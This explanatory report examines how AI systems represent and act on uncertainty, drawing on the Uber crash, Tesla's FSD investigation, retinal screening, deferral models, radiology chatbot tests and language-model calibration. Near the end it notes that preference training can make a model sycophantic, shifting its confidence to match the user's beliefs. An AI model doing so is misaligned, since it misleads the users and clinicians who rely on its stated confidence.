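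By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had no room to steer around the pedestrian. Uber had limited the software's braking to about three-quarters of what the police calculated the car could manage on that road, and it defined any situation that needed harder braking as an emergency. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that the delay was meant to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software didn't alert her during that second. By the time it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The software was designed to respond in that case by sounding a warning and slowing the car gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the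 pedestrian at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within both limits the car needed about 40 metres to stop. For the car to stop in time, the software would have had to predict the collision a little over two seconds before impact, when it still classified her as a bicycle in the next lane.

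### What probabilities could have changed

NTSB's timeline gives one label for each moment. Suppose the perception module had passed on a probability for every label instead. The prediction module could then have computed

P(crossing) = Σ P(label) × P(crossing | label)

where the sum runs over the four labels. Here are some invented numbers for a moment about three seconds before impact.

| Label | Probability | Chance of crossing, history discarded | Chance of crossing, history kept |
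|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 35% | 0 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 8% | 0 | 50% |
| All labels | 100% | 0 | 4% |

Label probabilities alone would not have helped here, because without the history, none of the labels led the system to predict a crossing path. With the history, the chance of a crossing path is 4%, forty times the level that justified braking in the earlier example of an object in the road. Label probabilities would also have removed the reason for discarding the history, since an object whose probabilities shift from "vehicle" towards "bicycle" is still the same object.

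The planner would then have needed some way to use the 4%. It could have slowed the car slightly, which does little harm if the object turns out to be harmless. A modest reduction in speed can matter a great deal. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system in 20 versions of the crash, assuming ideal sensors. In 17 of them the car missed the pedestrian because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Uber had switched Volvo's system off during automated driving, partly because the system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

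Uber's repairs after the crash did not depend on probabilities. The company made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB doesn't list a distribution over labels among the changes. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The simulation tested the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

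NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It did not present the crash as a failure to represent uncertainty. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had gone from two employees per car to one a few months earlier. NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

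These explanations are compatible with the one about uncertainty. Uber's design used a form of abstention by leaving hard cases to the human operator. But the software gave her no signal of uncertainty, either during the three seconds when the label kept changing or during the second when it delayed braking. Even a crude rule that counted label changes could have warned her earlier, though it is impossible to know whether she would have reacted in time.

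The answer to the first of the four questions is a partial yes for Uber's software, because it generated several possible paths for an object, but all of them assumed that the current label was right. The second question remains open, because NTSB's account doesn't establish whether Uber scored the software on its probabilities. The third answer is no, since a single label determined the paths. The fourth is close to no, because the one-second delay was a response to doubt but lasted as long for a probable collision as for a probable false alarm.

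### Passing uncertainty down the chain

Before the crash, Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal and colleagues had proposed a different design in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). They argued that each module should pass a probability distribution to the next, and that only the last step, choosing an action, should produce a single answer. They recommended using Bayesian deep learning to produce the distributions, so that these would include uncertainty from limited knowledge as well as from chance.

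Sampling is one way to build such a chain. The perception module samples 100 versions of the scene. As in the table above, the object is a vehicle in 45 of them and a pedestrian in 8. The prediction module then samples a path for the object in each version, and about four of the paths cross the road. The planner tries each possible action in all 100 versions and picks the one with the lowest average loss. Keeping the car's speed leads to a collision in about four versions, while slowing down leads to perhaps none.

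The most important outcomes may be too rare to appear in the samples. If a path has a probability of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 samples contains it. A car also has to repeat the whole calculation several times a second. Drawing more samples of dangerous events and then correcting for their frequency would help, but only if the designers know which events to look for.

The samples are also only as accurate as the modules that produce them. If the perception module gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01% when it should be 8%, passing on the full distribution won't help much.

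### Networks that predict several paths

Driving software has moved a long way towards using probabilities to predict where road users will go. In 2019, researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, published MultiPath, which predicts several possible paths for each road user and gives each one a probability. MultiPath and its successors are good evidence that driving software doesn't simply ignore uncertainty.

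A single prediction can be worse than useless when a driver has two options. If half the cars at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes straight ahead, off the road, where almost nobody drives. MultiPath starts with a fixed set of typical paths, called anchors, which the researchers found by grouping recorded paths that resembled each other. For a given scene, the network outputs a probability for each anchor, a correction that adapts the anchor to the scene, and a spread around each future position:

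p(path | scene) = Σ π(k) × N(path; anchor(k) + correction(k), spread(k))

Here π(k) is the probability of anchor k, and N is a bell curve centred on the corrected path at each moment. The network computes π(k) with a softmax and is trained by maximum likelihood, like an image classifier. At the T-junction, the network can give each turn a probability of 50%. MultiPath++, a successor from 2021, learns its anchors during training instead of fixing them in advance.

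Researchers also score this kind of uncertainty. In Waymo's motion prediction challenge, which uses its public driving data, a network may submit up to six paths for each road user over the next eight seconds, with a confidence for each path. Some scores depend on the confidences, but others count only the path closest to what happened. A network can do well on those other scores even if it gave that path a very low confidence, so they don't show whether a planner could rely on the confidences.

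Uber's software already generated several paths, so predicting several would not by itself have fixed it. The mistake came earlier, in the label and the missing history, and a prediction network of this type usually gets labels and histories from the perception module. Waymo's challenge also supplies road users that other software has already detected, tracked and labelled. The path probabilities mostly describe what a driver might choose to do. The network can give a high probability to the wrong path when the behaviour was rare in training, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night.

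Outsiders have a harder time establishing how a company's cars use the probabilities. In December 2025, Waymo described a system in which one component predicts the behaviour of other road users, proposes paths for the car and produces signals for checking those paths. This component closely links prediction and planning, the subject of the third question. But an outsider can't learn from such a general description how a 4% chance that a pedestrian will cross changes the car's speed.

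MultiPath and similar networks therefore pass the first question for uncertainty due to chance, but not for uncertainty due to ignorance. They also pass the second question. The third and fourth depend on the planner around the network, and for commercial cars the public mostly has to rely on what the operator says about it. McAllister and colleagues' design would pass all four if someone built it as described.

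### Noticing when the cameras cannot see

Every design so far starts with an object that the perception module has found. When fog or glare hides a car completely, the software has no label or path to attach a probability to. Driving software therefore also needs a way to detect that its sensors are failing.

Tesla uses a separate detector for this. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road at all times. FSD relies entirely on cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. The detector is supposed to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator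 of vehicle safety.)

A separate detector makes sense because a network's confidence can stay high on blurred and corrupted pictures. But Tesla removed another source of warnings when it dropped radar. Disagreement between two kinds of sensor is a sign of uncertainty, much like disagreement within an ensemble. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. He added that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. Jalopnik replies that fog, dust and sun glare, the conditions in the investigation, have little effect on radar.

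NHTSA is investigating whether the detector works. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Jalopnik reports that the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on that crash to NHTSA.

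NHTSA has not found a defect, only an "alleged defect". It says the available data "raise concerns" that the detector, both before and after the update, fails to recognise poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately. It does state that in the crashes it reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

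Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update, had it been installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes but not the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Much of what the public knows about the design comes from the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July. NHTSA asks about two versions, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, where Tesla set the threshold, and how often the detector missed poor visibility or reported it falsely. It also asks what confidence value triggers each alert and whether the driver can dismiss it. These questions are about a classifier with a threshold, and a threshold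 that catches more cases of poor visibility usually also produces more false alarms. In this invented example, the cameras see badly in 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving.

| Threshold | Bad minutes detected | Bad minutes missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 999 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the low threshold, 91% of the warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. With the high threshold, the detector misses 40% of the dangerous minutes. Uber was also worried about false alarms when it introduced the one-second delay.

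False alarms might also explain a change to Tesla's warnings, though nobody has established this. According to the letter, a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes real warnings easier to miss. NHTSA asks why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers' ability to react. It separately asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, and what trade-offs those changes involved.

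In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how the company understood the limits of a camera-only system. It also asks whether direct photon counting, a technique a Tesla representative mentioned on a 2025 earnings call, reduces problems such as glare. If it does, it would improve the camera images, which is different from detecting when those images are poor.

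Tesla's formal position is that the driver remains responsible. In a message to the company about statements it had made in August 2025, Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, noted that Tesla tells drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tesla's public statements have been less cautious. In the July letter, NHTSA lists posts in which Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes these posts has less reason to act on a yellow alert. NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits.

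The answer to the first question is partly yes, because Tesla's detector represents one kind of ignorance, the inability to see. The answer to the second appears to be yes, since NHTSA's questions imply that Tesla trained and tested the detector on examples of poor visibility. The investigation is about the third, because a warning that arrives just before impact hardly reaches the driver in time. On the fourth, the design depends on the driver to take over. NHTSA has asked whether the car itself brakes, slows or steers before FSD hands over control, and how long each step takes.

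Tesla was due to answer all 24 of NHTSA's requests by 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, the radar document and the confidence values that trigger alerts. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, which covers events up to mid-October 2026, lists no recall or final decision in the investigation.

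## Medical diagnosis: systems that can decline to answer

Abstention is a practical option for programs that screen for disease, and some medical products use it every day. There is usually time to take another photograph or refer the patient to a specialist, whereas a driver-assistance system that can't detect the road has to hand over control within seconds.

The most studied example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The disease is the leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States, and treatment works best when doctors find it early. But fewer than half of patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as doctors recommend. A program that reads retinal photographs at a primary care office could reach many of the others.

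### Three possible outputs

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a 2026 review. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, another 2026 review, the company unusually accepts contractual liability for the system's results and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it.

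An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the four photographs show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the operator can try up to three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try up to three times more. Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as tiny haemorrhages, and combines what it finds into one result. The output is "more than mild retinopathy detected", "not detected" or "insufficient quality".

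*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on patients at ten primary care sites. The company funded the trial. Specialist readers judged each patient independently, using photographs of a wider area and a scan of the retina. They finished grading 852 patients, with these results.

| Output of IDx-DR | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Total |
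|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |

The trial's two main figures are a sensitivity of 87.2%, the share of diseased patients whom the system detected, and a specificity of 90.7%, the share of healthy patients whom it cleared. The specificity is corrected for the trial's recruitment of extra high-risk patients. Both figures leave out the 33 patients with no usable photographs, but the system's safety depends partly on what a clinic does when the system declines to answer. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease reach one, or 88%. If it sends them home, only 173 do, or 83%.

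Patients with poor photographs are not a random sample. In the trial, cataracts, which cloud the lens, made it harder to get usable photographs. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) found that human readers in one city's screening programme also called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. It notes that clinics typically refer patients with ungradable images because about half of them have significant eye disease.

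The "insufficient quality" output covers only one kind of uncertainty. A patient with sharp photographs and a borderline sign of disease gets the same "detected" result as a patient with an obvious case. In the trial, 73% of the "detected" results and 96% of the "not detected" results were right, but the output doesn't distinguish the 65 false alarms from the 173 real cases. The version sold in Europe grades the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), but these grades don't measure the system's confidence.

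This design is reasonably defensible. A family doctor only has to decide whether to refer the patient, and the system's threshold already determines that. Learning that a positive result had a 60% chance of being right probably wouldn't change the referral, but it could help the eye clinic decide whom to see first.

The system can also perform worse on photographs that pass the quality check than it did in the laboratory. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than the system's sensitivity in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to the trial's photographers, who were clinic staff with four hours of training.

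Judged by the four questions, IDx-DR handles uncertainty about image quality well, because the operator learns of it and responds with a new photograph, eye drops or a referral. For the diagnosis itself, the answer to the third question is no.

### Refused photographs in Thailand

Only 4% of patients in the American trial ended up without a result. A similar system from Google operated in much worse conditions in Thailand, where about 200 retinal specialists served 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these people every year. Nurses took the photographs and sent them to a specialist elsewhere, a process that took up to ten weeks. Google's system could return a result in under ten minutes.

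For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics that used the system. The nurses had reason to welcome it, because many could recognise an abnormal retina but not say how severe the disease was. Some also hoped the system would back them up when doctors dismissed their judgment.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to keep its accuracy high, set it to reject any image below a fixed standard of quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. When the system rejected an image, they had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard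 for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system analysed the images remotely.

If Thailand met its target, it would screen 2.7 million people a year. By a rough calculation, a 20% refusal rate would mean that 540,000 of them needed a specialist only because the system refused their photographs. That is about eleven patients per specialist every working day. At the 4% rate of the American trial, it would be about two.

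Chow's rule sets a lower confidence threshold for answering when abstaining does more harm. In these clinics, abstaining meant a day's travel for the patient and used up an appointment with one of very few specialists. A threshold chosen to protect accuracy doesn't reflect either of these harms.

Google's researchers reduced this burden without changing the threshold. They changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). MIT Technology Review also suggested training nurses to judge borderline images and adapting the model to handle imperfect ones. Michael Abràmoff, who led the IDx-DR trial and ran the company, told the magazine that an AI system should fit into a process in which people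 discuss sources of uncertainty instead of simply rejecting them. The same criticism applies to his system's third output when a clinic has no good plan for handling it.

A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The deep-learning system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons including retinopathy, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Regional specialists also read every image as a precaution, so the study couldn't measure how much of their time the system would save without this check.

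### A second model that decides whom to rely on

Learned deferral trains a second model on past cases to decide whether to rely on the machine or the clinician. It is meant to account for whether a human would do any better, which a check on image quality can't measure.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, a system of this kind developed mostly by Google researchers. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, because regulation or intellectual property often prevents a hospital from modifying it. It uses only the model's confidence score, a number that is higher when the model's output points more strongly to disease.

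To train CoDoC, developers need the model's score, the clinician's diagnosis and the correct diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, for each past case. CoDoC then estimates, for each possible score, whether clinicians would have improved on the model's answer. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the diagnostic model reports cancer only when its score is above 0.5, so it misses every cancer in both groups.

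| Model's score | Cases | Cancers | Cancers the clinicians found | Clinicians' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.40 | 1,000 | 20 | 14 | 60 |
| About 0.05 | 10,000 | 5 | 2 | 600 |

Suppose the hospital considers finding one more cancer worth ten false alarms. For scores near 0.40, deferring to a clinician finds 14 more cancers and adds 60 false alarms, for a net gain of 14 × 10 − 60 = 80, so CoDoC defers. For scores near 0.05, deferring finds 2 more cancers and adds 600 false alarms, for a net gain of 2 × 10 − 600 = −580, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer. Above 0.5 the trade-off reverses, because clinicians can cancel the model's false alarms but may also dismiss real cancers.

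Unlike Chow's rule, CoDoC doesn't assign a fixed penalty to abstention. It also doesn't need calibrated scores, because it learns from the records how to interpret each score. Because cancers are rare, the training data may contain so few that several rules for deferring look equally good by chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across cases with similar scores. On large datasets, smoothing performed about as well as a direct search for the best thresholds, but on a small one it worked better on new cases.

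Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from Britain and the United States, and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Five commercial programs used to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis had already processed the chest X-rays. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Task | Clinicians | Model alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, one reader | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 64.4%, 96.5% |
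| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third manufacturer | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, fifth manufacturer | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. When CoDoC deferred to this procedure, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. False alarms fell by 25% according to the paper's summary, or by about a fifth, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, when calculated from its rounded specificities.

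For two of the five tuberculosis programs, CoDoC gave no real improvement. In the last row of the table, it reduced false alarms but also missed more disease. To find out whether a better deferral rule existed, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it directly on the test cases, and let it defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Even then, it barely improved on those two programs. Both programs were already better than the radiologists, and their scores contained almost no information about which cases a radiologist would get right. No deferral method using only the confidence score could have done much better, however well calibrated the score was.

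CoDoC worked despite some changes that usually cause trouble. The British and American mammogram model lost accuracy at an American screening centre whose population it had not trained on. After Dvijotham and colleagues retrained only the deferral step on local cases, the combination beat both the model and the radiologists, and they report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. In the British data, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model was less reliable, although it was not given their ages.

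All of these results come from simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical setting hypothetical. The radiologists in those records had read a normal mix of cases, but with CoDoC they would see mostly the cases that were hard for the model, and might read them differently. The method also weighs missed disease against false alarms but does not account for clinicians' time. It could therefore overload a clinic like those in Thailand, even though the workload fell in the British example.

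### Scoring the answer "I don't know"

General-purpose chatbots have no separate model to decide when to defer, so the chatbot itself has to detect when a case is too hard. RadLE 2.0, a July 2026 test from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, measures how well chatbots do this in radiology. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, on which radiologists got 83% of cases right and the best model got about 30%.

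The new version also scores confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports results for 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, a model either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". At high confidence, a correct answer earns the full 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. "I don't know" scores zero, and the maximum total is 2,000.

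Suppose one model answers every case at full confidence, gets 110 right and 90 wrong, and scores 200. Another gets 90 right and 20 wrong at full confidence, and answers "I don't know" to the other 90. It scores 700, despite making fewer correct diagnoses.

Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the models and nearly matched the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led on a third measure, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it hands over the uncertain ones. The ranking therefore depends on which measure matters most to a hospital.

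According to the laboratory, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) and models trained specifically for medicine were especially bad at declining. They attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence. Medical training evidently hadn't taught the medical models when to decline.

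If the penalty for a wrong answer matches the reward for a right one at every level of confidence, the scoring encourages models to overstate their confidence. A model that is 60% sure expects to gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points by claiming full confidence, but only 1 point by claiming a middle level, if that level is worth 5 points either way. Its best strategy would be to claim full confidence above 50% and decline to answer below it. This rewards sensible abstention but isn't a proper scoring rule, because it gives the model no reason to report 60% honestly. A penalty that grows faster than the reward would correct this. A full scientific paper, with a classification of the errors, is still to come.

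Training can make a radiology model's confidence ratings more reliable. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write reports and rate its confidence in each sentence. Of the statements it rated 6 or higher, 47% were factually correct, compared with 64% of those it rated 10. For the original model, the figures were 43% and 45%, so its ratings were almost useless for deciding what a radiologist should check. The trained model's ratings were more useful, but it gave only 53 statements a 10, and more than a third of those were wrong.

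### What people do with a stated confidence

Displaying a confidence level helps a patient only if it leads someone to a better decision. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that it should, because a doctor who sees every prediction presented the same way may trust the bad ones too much and the good ones too little. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that refers a case to a doctor when it estimates more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the system is underconfident, it wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right. If it is overconfident, patients get needless treatment or miss treatment they need.

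They also describe how the display could backfire. A program that estimates breast cancer stage might show 95% intervals so wide that they include early-stage cancer for many healthy people. Doctors might then decide the program is too vague to be useful and always override it, even if the intervals are correct. A narrower interval, covering the middle half of the distribution, might be more useful to them.

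Experiments on whether showing people a model's confidence improves their decisions have given mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy had people predict strangers' incomes with help from a model. People who could see the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. People and the model tended to find the same cases hard, so a person who distrusted a doubtful prediction had nothing better to replace it with. CoDoC had the same problem with the two best tuberculosis programs. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2024), Laura Marusich and colleagues found that calibrated uncertainty for each case did improve decisions in online experiments. Neither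 paper tested doctors treating patients, so both are weak evidence about hospitals.

Doctors' expressions of confidence aren't well calibrated either. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared the wording of radiologists' X-ray reports with CT scans of the same patients, which show more detail. Calibration varied between radiologists and between diseases. The paper's correction would change "absent" to "may" in some reports on a partly collapsed lung, and "present" and "likely" to "may" for fluid in the lungs. When a program refers a doubtful case to a radiologist, the radiologist's stated confidence may therefore need correcting too.

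Doctors may also get worse over time at handling the cases a system leaves to them. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they detected precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes. But if AI use did cause the decline, a system that defers only its hardest cases relies on skills its users have fewer chances to practise.

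### What regulators ask for

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices doesn't bind manufacturers, so its decisions on individual products show more clearly what it requires. Before the IDx-DR trial, it discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the company. Abràmoff and colleagues also reported how often the system gave a result. All three measures are averages over patients, and the FDA authorised a device whose diagnostic output includes no confidence estimate.

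That fits MIT Technology Review's description of the American and European rules in 2020, which it said focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a system to improve patients' health. The refusals in Thailand show one problem with that approach. A developer can make a system's answers more accurate by having it refuse more images, but the accuracy figure leaves out the patients who then have to travel.

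The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, focuses more on the people who use a system. Its requirements for high-risk systems, a category meant to include many medical devices, did not yet apply to those devices as of October 2026. Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and override them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the manufacturer must declare in the instructions for use.

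None of the three articles explicitly requires a confidence level for each patient. A regulator could argue that a doctor can't interpret a result of "detected" appropriately without one, and a manufacturer could reply that the declared sensitivity and specificity are enough. The accuracy that Article 15 requires manufacturers to declare would be the same for a patient with an obvious haemorrhage as for one with a faint mark that might be a reflection.

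## Language models: how training changes what a model reports about its confidence

A chatbot computes many probabilities even when it gives a wrong diagnosis with full confidence. Chatbots run on language models, networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, then does the same for the next token. A user wants to know whether the answer is true, but these probabilities are for the next token.

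### Likely text and true statements

Language models learn from text that contains jokes, fiction and common mistakes as well as facts. After the words "The moon is made of", a model may give "cheese" a higher probability than "rock". This is a good prediction of text if people write "cheese" there more often.

A model also spreads its probability over many ways of wording the same answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" 30%, "It's Canberra" 25%, "The capital is Canberra" 20% and "Sydney" 25%. No single wording gets more than 30%, but the three that name Canberra add up to 75%. Longer answers look even less likely, because the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 20-token sentence has a probability of 90%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%, even if the only uncertainty was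 about wording.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities it gives the tokens in its final answer can be far too high. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured confidence by the average probability of these tokens, and the calibration error was 36% on one set of questions. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes it, so the tokens are highly probable whether or not the answer is right.

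### The first results, 2022 and 2023

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem, because each option has a letter and the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues used this format in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) to test Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. The largest model gave well-calibrated probabilities on a wide range of questions, and calibration nearly always improved with size. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

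For questions without fixed options, researchers had a language model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved the calibration. Showing the model several of its own answers to the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short.

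Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the training target. They evaluated the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't, which is 0.5 for random guessing. After training on trivia only, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.61 on completing stories. Training on the other tasks as well raised the story score to 0.85. The predictions were often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because they were too low.

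Nearly all of these were base models, trained only to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes instruction tuning (imitating good responses to requests) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern that occurs even when accuracy improves.

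Newer models can be better calibrated than older ones, even if post-training makes each of them less well calibrated than its own base model. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

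### Why post-training distorts the probabilities

Base models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. If 60% of similar passages continue with A and 40% with B, the model gets the best expected score by giving A 60% and B 40%.

Post-training often uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that, among cases the model can't tell apart, answer A is correct 60% of the time and answer B is correct 40% of the time. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always answers A gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, although the evidence for A is no stronger than before.

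The KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the original, only limits this effect. With a penalty of weight β, the best new probabilities are

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(expected reward / β)

With β = 0.1, the probability of A in this example rises from 60% to about 92%. Training on human preferences sharpens the probabilities in the same way, with a reward model's score in place of correctness. It can also cause sycophancy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that a sycophantic model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

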